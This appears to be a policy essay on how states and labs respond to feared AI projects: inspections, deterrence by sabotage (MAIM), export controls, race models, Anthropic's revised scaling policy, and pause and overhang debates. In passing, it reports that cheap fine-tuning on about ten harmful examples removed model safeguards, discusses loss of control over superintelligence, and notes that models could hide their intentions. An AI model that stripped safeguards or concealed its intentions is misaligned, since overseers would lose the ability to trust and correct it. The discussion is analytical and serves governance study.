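Iran's nuclear programme was much more advanced than Iraq's or Syria's. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but that day Israel began a bombing campaign, which the United States joined, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the other three plants. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the fourth plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

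Iran suspended inspections after the attacks. On 9 September 2025 it agreed with the IAEA on a way to restart them, but UN sanctions returned later that month at the request of Britain, France and Germany, and Iran said it would suspend the arrangement (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The head of the IAEA (2025) told its Board in November that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that were not bombed. The Board then passed a resolution on Iran, and Iran responded by declaring the September arrangement terminated (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says that Iran has since halted visits to the undamaged sites too, except the Bushehr power plant.

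A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, included further attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA stopped all its inspections in Iran that month and resumed them around the beginning of June, but only at Bushehr (IAEA, 2026). Later in June its head, Rafael Grossi, signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under an interim deal between Washington and Tehran, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported in November that Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

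Before the attacks, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to check such material every month. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors have not verified the stock since June 2025, which means about 17 missed checks by November 2026. The IAEA can no longer conclude that Iran has diverted none of it, but this doesn't show that Iran is building a weapon.

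Iran blames the attackers for the lack of inspections. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that Iran would not accept being bombed and then asked for details of its sites, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that no technical or safety problem now keeps inspectors out. Their joint statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), also lists obligations Iran had neglected for years. The Board had found Iran in breach of its agreement the day before the bombing began, so access was far from perfect. But inspectors were about to see the fourth plant, and without the attacks they would probably still know roughly how much enriched uranium Iran had and where it was.

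It is harder to judge whether the attacks made an Iranian bomb more likely. Iran lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium, but it may have kept the uranium it had already enriched most of the way to weapons grade. If it did, and it also has a small secret enrichment plant, the attacks may have left the world worse off than inspections would have. Without such a plant, the attacks may have delayed a bomb by several years.

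Attacks have a clearer effect on concealment. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says that Iran built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). This explanation serves his interests, but a government that expects air raids does have reason to build underground. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع*, an American institute has identified a fortified mountain site at Behjatabad, where construction began in December 2025. The institute says the site may be for missiles, but that a nuclear purpose can't be ruled out.

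The IAEA Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026 by 23 votes to 3 (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any action by the Council. Other governments may conclude that declaring a site does not protect it, which would make them slower to give an AI inspectorate a list of their data centres.

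### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

One influential proposal would make attacks on AI projects the basis of peace between the leading powers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. As Hatz explains, it adapts Mutual Assured Destruction, the idea that nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return. The reasoning goes as follows:

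1. The first state to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the system, it would endanger them as well.
2. Its rivals lose in either case, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They have the means. Spies can find out what the project is doing, insiders can spoil a training run, and hackers can damage chips, cooling or power supplies. If all this fails, missiles can destroy the data centre.
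4. A state that expects such sabotage has little to gain from trying to dominate, so it doesn't try.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the leading powers are already in roughly this position. They want governments to make it more stable by telling each other how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and eventually inspecting one another's projects.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond to an attack that nobody could overlook, whereas under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds, while the evidence is still incomplete. Critics therefore object that the trigger is unclear. In response, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose watching for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and each generation speeds up the next. This is more specific than "superintelligence", but it may develop gradually. Even METR's team disagreed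 about some of its findings on the acceleration at Anthropic, and a foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgment with worse access.

Small errors in estimating the danger from a rival's project could lead a government to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 20% chance that the project will cause a loss it values at 1,000. Sabotage would halve that chance and so avoid an expected loss of 100. But it would also bring a 5% chance of a war, which the government values as a loss of 3,000. That is an expected loss of 150, so the government holds back. If its spies then put the chance of the project causing the loss at 40%, sabotage would avoid an expected loss of 200, and the government would attack, even if the rival had changed nothing.

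A second objection is that states could hide their projects or spread them over many sites. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that a bid for dominance would need huge data centres and many staff, so satellites would spot the buildings and some employees would talk to spies. This reply is convincing for the largest training runs today, but less so if developers keep getting better at splitting a run across smaller sites. Destroying a data centre also leaves intact the researchers' knowledge and any copy of the model stored elsewhere. On Braut-Hegghammer's reasoning, the United States and China resemble the advanced states that an attack is least likely to stop.

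Guarding against sabotage could also make AI development harder to monitor. A government that expects foreign agents among its researchers will restrict what staff say and whom they meet. Outside evaluators would be among the first to lose access. Rivals would then know less about the programme and have more reason to fear the worst.

The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. The proposal's defence is that governments would start with limited, covert sabotage and use missiles only as a last resort, and that an unrestrained race would be more dangerous. Israel's attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor show how quickly sabotage can lead to bombing. In April 1979, Israeli agents blew up parts of the reactor at a factory in France. Iraq continued the project, and Israel bombed the finished reactor two years later. Iraq could do little in return, but the United States and China both have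 nuclear weapons. A data centre's owner might also mistake an accident for an attack.

None of the attacks on Iraq, Syria or Iran tests the proposal fairly, because the target could not threaten the attacker's own programme. They show, however, that fear of attack may lead a government to move its programme deeper underground instead of giving it up. Even if MAIM is a poor policy, it may be a reasonable prediction of how states will behave. If so, governments would benefit from agreeing in advance how to report accidents, and the planned US-China channel for AI incidents might help.

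### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 without an inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government helped negotiate the convention and greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police removed hospital records. Western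 governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

The convention backfired only if it made the Soviet programme larger or more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s, which is evidence against this, and it had other reasons to expand the programme. Genetic engineering was becoming possible, and prominent scientists told the leadership that the country was falling behind. President Nixon had announced in 1969 that the United States was ending its own programme, but some Soviet officials apparently did not believe it had.

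Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison. States could legally own them for most of the Cold War, and both superpowers accumulated tens of thousands of tonnes. The Soviet Union would probably have shown no more restraint with biological weapons if they had been legal too, so it is more likely that the Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet programme than that it caused it.

The ban may still have made the Soviet programme more dangerous in some respects. A secret arsenal is worth more when rivals have given up theirs, and the ban gave Soviet leaders a stronger reason to hide the work in civilian institutes. It probably also made Western governments less watchful. Secrecy hindered an honest investigation of the Sverdlovsk accident, though military laboratories are secretive even without a treaty. But the convention also discouraged some countries from starting programmes,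 though nobody knows how many.

From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The convention still has no inspectorate.

### What inspectors added to the chemical ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons and the factories that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors watch members destroy the weapons and visit the factories to check that nobody is producing more. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none ever has.

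By July 2023, members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The biological convention has nothing comparable. However, the chemical weapons inspectors could confirm only the destruction of declared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet the OPCW's investigators later found that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. Russia said it had destroyed its last stocks in 2017, and the following year somebody used a Soviet-designed nerve agent in an attempted murder in the English city of Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia, which denies responsibility.

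The chemical and biological weapons conventions differ in more than inspections. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon and large plants to make it, whereas a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large one. The chemical convention also came after the Cold War, when both superpowers wanted to get rid of old stocks anyway. Inspectors deserve some of the credit for its better record, but these other differences make it impossible to say how much.

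The comparison suggests treating AI training and finished models differently. Inspectors could check compliance with a ban on large training runs much as they check chemical factories. A ban on possessing a model already in circulation would probably be as hard to verify as a ban on keeping bacteria.

Biopreparat suggests how a government might cheat on a training ban. It could present its buildings as ordinary research institutes, so it did not need to hide them. A data centre that serves millions of customers would be equally good cover for a forbidden training run, which satellite images would not reveal. Without inspectors inside, or a technical way to confirm how the chips are being used, detecting violations would depend on whistleblowers and spies.

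### Whether restricting open models hides their users

The concealment argument also applies to companies and individuals. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run and modify it. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting such models without offering a supervised alternative would hide risks, because people would turn to informal channels or foreign providers. Gomes adds that countries without large data centres would become more dependent on the few that have them.

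The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips before American authorities broke it up. The consulting firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025, and 69% had evidence or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both examples show people evading rules, but they don't show that the rules increased total risk, because some people will have obeyed them and neither figure measures how many. The survey also concerned workplace bans on public chatbots, which are very different from a law against publishing model weights.

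Open-weight models are already hard to monitor. As Gomes acknowledges, someone who downloads one and runs it on a private computer leaves no record with a provider. Hugging Face alone hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Restricting future releases would therefore remove little oversight of these users. But it could take away outsiders' chance to study new models themselves, since researchers can examine open weights without the developer's permission.

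Gomes also argues that restrictions miss the main weakness. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards by training it further on as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The method worked on an open model and, through OpenAI's own service, on a closed one. This shows that keeping weights private is not enough. But a company that runs a closed model can see the customer's requests, cancel the account and fix the weakness for everyone, while the publisher of an open model can do none of this for copies already downloaded.

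The strength of the concealment argument depends on when the restriction comes. Before a model is published, a restriction can keep a dangerous ability from spreading, at least until another developer releases a similar model. After publication, a ban on possession would mainly affect people willing to obey it, and researchers who had found a flaw in the model might hesitate to report it. A government could monitor the market for large modifications that need many chips, but it could hardly detect those that need few.

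Gomes would prefer to publish weights widely and put safeguards in the hardware, so that chips could record large training runs and limit unapproved ones. This would require new chips, and people could keep using old ones. A second option is to offer subsidised access to capable models in monitored data centres. Gomes expects this to keep more activity visible than restriction alone. Universities and small companies would have less reason to look for illicit copies. People who want to avoid oversight would still look for them, but a government could concentrate its investigators on that smaller group.

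## Joining the race and holding rivals back

A government or company that fears a rival's project can try to finish first, or it can try to slow the rival down. Neither requires an attack or a ban. But joining the race may make everyone hurry, and a rival cut off from its suppliers may develop its own supply.

### The race for the atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a uranium bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The US Army took over American bomb research in 1942. Its Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion.

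By then Germany had given up on a wartime bomb. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that it couldn't build one in time to affect the war and handed most of the research to civilian institutes, which continued with a small reactor project. In November 1944 American intelligence officers found a leading physicist's papers in Strasbourg and learned how little the Germans had achieved. Joseph Rotblat left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos soon afterwards because the reason for the work had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities.

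The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Physicists everywhere knew about fission, so some state would probably have built a bomb eventually. But the Manhattan Project brought it sooner and gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry. Soviet spies also obtained much of the design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. The project continued even after it was no longer needed to counter a German bomb, because by late 1944 the United States had spent most of the money, was still at war with Japan, and had officials who were thinking about the Soviet Union.

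### From Google DeepMind to OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and from OpenAI's publications.

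Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading laboratory, in 2014. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, two of OpenAI's founders recalled Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, could create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In April 2026, Musk told a jury that OpenAI's story began when Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", apparently for putting humans ahead of machines (Fortune, 2026).

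The founders planned for safety. In an email OpenAI has published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But much of the early correspondence is about winning. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would look hopeless beside Google's or Facebook's spending. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his recruits, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that OpenAI would hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind".

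In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published email, warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to give away AI research might increase the risk to the world. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI. By October 2022, Altman saw openness as a way to hold others back. In an email to the board, quoted by Willison (2026), he proposed releasing a small model before a competitor did, partly to make it harder for new efforts to get funding.

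In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the nonprofit mission. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) that the jury found he had sued too late and that the judge dismissed his claims. So the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The emails are good evidence of what the founders told each other, though opponents in a lawsuit chose many of them.

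### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei had run OpenAI's safety team and a team studying scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. He left in December 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they launched Anthropic four weeks later, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*. Their stated concern was safety. A Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished also describes disputes over power and credit.

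Amodei runs a competitor because he thinks it can change the others. In an interview quoted in Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender*, he said he hoped Anthropic's existence would cause other organisations "to become more like us". Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports Sutskever's testimony that, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic at first expressed excitement about merging with OpenAI. The deal might have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

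### Whether the founders sped up the race

There is a fairly strong case that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up the race. OpenAI bid up researchers' pay, and its work on scaling showed the whole industry that larger models would reliably be better. Google had a capable chatbot in 2022 but largely kept it internal. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google declared an internal emergency and released its own chatbot within months. Anthropic then became a third serious competitor. In November 2026, it and its selling shareholders sought up to $64.4 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1 trillion.

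The case against starts with Google, whose researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Its DeepMind lab had aimed at general AI since 2010. Anthropic had a working version of its Claude model in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared speeding up the race. ChatGPT came out a few months later, so Anthropic's restraint did little to delay the race.

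The founders may also have made the race more careful. Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic publishing its first one in September 2023. Anthropic is praising itself here, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes these frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Without competitors, Google might have had several more years to work on safety, or it might have used that time to build stronger models that few outsiders knew about.

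OpenAI probably brought forward the products and the spending, but it is less clear that it brought forward the underlying science by much. Nobody knows whether better safety practices have made up for the lost time. Either way, Altman's 2015 argument has a weakness. If AI is coming anyway, any founder who trusts himself more than the leader has a reason to join the race, no matter how many others already have. Worry about one laboratory has led to the founding of at least three more, including xAI, which Musk founded after leaving OpenAI.

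### What chip export controls have done

A government can instead try to slow the rival down. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, responded with the H800, a version for China with slower connections between chips. The department banned sales of that chip to China a year later. The policy has since changed several times. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of a weaker chip, the H20, then allowed them in exchange for a share of the revenue, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200. In November 2026 it tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips.

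People who argue that the controls failed usually cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips and put the cost of the final run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Its engineers rewrote low-level software to make up for the slow connections between chips. Scarcity plausibly encouraged this efficiency. In January 2025, its R1 model came close to OpenAI's best released model on many reasoning tests. But DeepSeek had acquired the H800s while they were legal, so its success is as much evidence of a gap in the first rules as of the effect of strict ones.

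Chinese developers have complained of a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model lagged behind leading closed models in world knowledge because it had been trained with less computing power. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He contrasted the computing power OpenAI could devote to research with that of his own team, which used most of its capacity to serve customers.

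The controls have also strengthened China's effort to make its own chips, though Beijing set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, long before the controls began. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. The developer Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware. Making chips in quantity is harder, and a US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Two months later the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into technical trouble and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

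This evidence suggests that the export controls slowed Chinese developers without stopping them, and that the effect may fade as Chinese chips improve. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the policy a failure in 2025, but his company stood to lose billions of dollars in sales. The effect is hard to measure because no one can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the controls, and smuggling makes it harder.

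Slowing China also does not necessarily make AI safer. A Chinese industry that needs no imported chips would have less reason to accept the inspections that Belfield wants to require of chip buyers. The controls may have added to Beijing's distrust of any American proposal to limit AI.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this kind of contest into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

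- Each of the *n* teams has a capability, *c*, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

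Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1 in *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

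With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the risk is 80%. The table gives the risk when *µ* = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
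| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely, which counts against founding a new laboratory. They recommend merging teams and building trust. They also found, to their surprise, that teams take the least risk when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities.

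Extra teams lower the risk instead of raising it when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. If *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Teams in the model learn only about each other's capability, so the result about information seems to be an argument against reports that tell developers how far ahead their rivals are. A monitor can also report how careful a developer is, and teams that could check each other's precautions could agree to strengthen them together. A monitoring body might therefore publish more about safeguards than about progress.

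In the model, export controls have opposite effects on the leader's safety: they widen its lead, which raises safety, and increase enmity, which lowers it. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.6. If controls widened the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 0.8, safety would fall to 0.5. A government that restricts a rival's chips would need to know both changes, and it can measure the lead much more easily than the enmity.

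The model leaves out a lot. It assumes one race with one winner, whereas several companies had serious incidents in July 2026. It treats every precaution as a competitive disadvantage, though some customers will pay for an AI they can trust. It also assumes that a leader will relax once it knows it is far ahead, which doesn't always happen. The Manhattan Project did not slow down after documents found in Strasbourg showed that Germany was far behind.

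### When one developer slows down alone

The usual argument against a unilateral slowdown is that the developers most likely to slow down are the ones who care most about safety. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate among people worried about AI, describes this as using up the careful side's lead. An organisation two years ahead can spend almost all of that time on safety research and still finish first, but one level with a reckless rival can't slow down without falling behind. The debate also raised the problem of an overhang, which may further reduce the benefit of a pause.

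Few campaigners ask one country to pause alone. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes several who want the United States and China to stop together. Companies still face the question of whether to slow down alone, because each can do so today.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same attitude to risk, so they don't address a race between a careful team and a careless one, but their rules can be applied to such a race. Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 that don't know each other's capability, and let the careful team raise its safety from 0.5 to 1.

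| What the rival does | Risk of disaster before | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its safety at 0.5 | 50% | 44% |
| Starts at 0.5, then chooses what is best for itself | 50% | 12% |
| Keeps its safety at 0.2 | 73% | 78% |

Slowing down alone reduces the risk in the first two rows. In the second row, the rival also becomes more careful because it needs to cut fewer corners to win. The slowdown backfires only against the rival that takes few precautions whatever happens, because that rival then wins 98% of the time. Even then, the careful team does best by keeping its safety at about 0.5, far above the rival's 0.2, so the model does not justify a developer becoming as careless as its most careless competitor.

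A developer also gives up less by briefly delaying a release than by halting training. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public for two months in 2026 but could keep using it internally, so its research need not have fallen behind.

### Anthropic's changed promise

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this commitment with one that depends on its competitors.

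Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that total risk depends on all developers. It says that if Anthropic paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. An executive quoted by Semafor said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

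The new promise applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally identifies as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It would delay development or deployment in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
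- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

Neither applies if even one competitor is close behind and careless. The exception has some logic, because a lone pause is most likely to backfire then. But that is also when Anthropic would be under the most commercial pressure to continue, and the company itself decides whether the exception applies.

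Anthropic also says it made the change because it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and because it considers some of the strongest security measures impossible for one company. It kept its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons and added regular risk reports, which outsiders would review in some cases. These are real commitments, but none of them requires Anthropic to stop.

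Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. They ask why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. The company's history supports this objection. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed its example when they wrote their own frameworks, they may also follow its retreat. Rivals also learn little about what a developer will do from a pledge that ends when it becomes burdensome.

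The original pledge might have failed anyway, because a company choosing between its own rule and falling behind could have rewritten the rule when it faced that choice, with less explanation. Stating the exception in advance is more honest. It also gives competitors a reason to show that they are careful, since their evidence can trigger Anthropic's promise to delay.

Events since February have made the question more urgent. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. That is close to the company's mark of two years' progress in one, although the two measures use different baselines. In September, Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI development, but Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) reads the company's October prospectus as saying that it won't slow down on its own. The prospectus also presents using AI to improve AI as something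 Anthropic must achieve or lose to its rivals. A company with that business plan has a strong interest in believing that pausing alone would be dangerous.

An outside body could test that belief by comparing developers' progress and precautions. METR deliberately avoided such comparisons in its assessment of four companies, and its contracts would normally stop it from telling Anthropic what it had seen at OpenAI. Anthropic's promise thus depends on evidence that no monitoring body can currently provide. A monitor with access to all the leading developers could avoid revealing how any of them trains its models by telling each one only whether it has a significant lead and whether its rivals meet a common safety standard.

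## Pauses and the risk of a sudden catch-up

A developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to a rival. If every developer paused together, this would not happen, but AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. Chipmakers would keep improving their chips and researchers would keep having ideas during the pause, and developers could then use all of this at once. This build-up of unused computing power and know-how is known as an overhang.

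### How an overhang builds up

Opponents of a pause set out the argument in 2023, when campaigners were asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. It has four steps:

1. Most proposals for a pause cover the training of models but leave out the design of chips, which have many other uses.
2. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, developers would get 16 times as much for their money after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years.
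3. When the pause ended, a developer could skip the models it would otherwise have built in between and go straight to a much stronger one.
4. People would then have less time to find the faults in one model before the next arrived. They also couldn't use a well-tested model to help check one that was only slightly stronger.

Some of these critics thought nearly all the catastrophic risk from AI came from sudden jumps of this kind. On that view, the harm from a pause that made a jump more likely could outweigh the benefit of the extra research time.

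They also doubted that researchers would use the time well, because during a pause researchers can test their ideas only on existing models. Before 2020, researchers had no general language models to study, and much of their theoretical work had little bearing on the systems developers later built.

This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The critics thought GPT-4 was already fairly well aligned, which would have left researchers little to learn from it. After the incidents of July 2026, researchers limited to existing models for a year would have plenty to study. The critics also expected progress to be gradual unless a pause disrupted it, but METR has since found an acceleration at Anthropic, which makes that less certain.

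### How large the jump would be

The size of an overhang depends on how long the pause lasts and what continues during it. If the only change were that the price of computing power fell at the rate above, developers could buy about 15% more with the same money after a six-month pause. But they also spend more every year, and the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, they would have twice as much available after a six-month pause.

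The true figure would probably lie between these two. Nobody can store unused hours on a chip, so an overhang consists of new chips and better methods. Some companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers and could later use those chips for training. Others would order fewer, which would leave chipmakers with less money to develop the next generation.

A catch-up also doesn't make AI more advanced than it would have been without the pause. If a developer stops for a year and then works at twice its old pace, it returns to its original schedule a year after resuming. Until then its models are weaker than they would have been. The pause increases the danger only if one fast year is more dangerous than the two ordinary years it replaces.

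Governments could also lift a pause gradually, for example by raising a limit on training runs every month. The critics replied that developers would still have more hardware than if they had never paused, and that politicians were unlikely to keep to a careful schedule. The second point is a plausible forecast, since the pressure to lift a pause quickly would be greatest when a rival was catching up.

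### Pauses that nobody ends

Critics also warned in 2023 that a temporary pause could become permanent. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a complete phase-out. An AI pause might be even harder to end if governments demanded proof that a new model was safe, because nobody knows how to prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions. The overhang would add to the difficulty, because a longer pause would increase the expected jump and so strengthen the case for extending the pause.

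As training became cheaper, enforcement would also extend to ordinary businesses and become more intrusive. By one rough estimate, human-level AI might eventually take 10^24 operations to train, which cost about $1 million in 2023. A government might then have to restrict what researchers publish too, and the critics feared that a pause of several decades would require a global police state.

This is a serious argument against a pause with no planned end, but it has little bearing on a one-year pause. It is a reason to write into the rules either an end date or a condition that developers could meet.

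### Bostrom's case for a late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence with a book in 2014. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. An overhang is one of them, and he adds that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI first. Other items on the list include:

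- The pause comes too early. People conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.
- An exemption for national security moves AI work from companies to the armed forces, where fewer outsiders can see it.
- Governments ignore the calls for a pause, no catastrophe follows, and the people who warned of one lose their credibility.
- States that have agreed to pause accuse each other of cheating, which leads to conflict.
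- The economy goes into recession, and people fight harder over what remains.
- The world stays exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.

Bostrom calls these possibilities "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. He also says a failed campaign might do some good, for instance by increasing funding for safety research. A government could use the list to look for weaknesses in a particular proposal, but the list doesn't show that pauses usually backfire.

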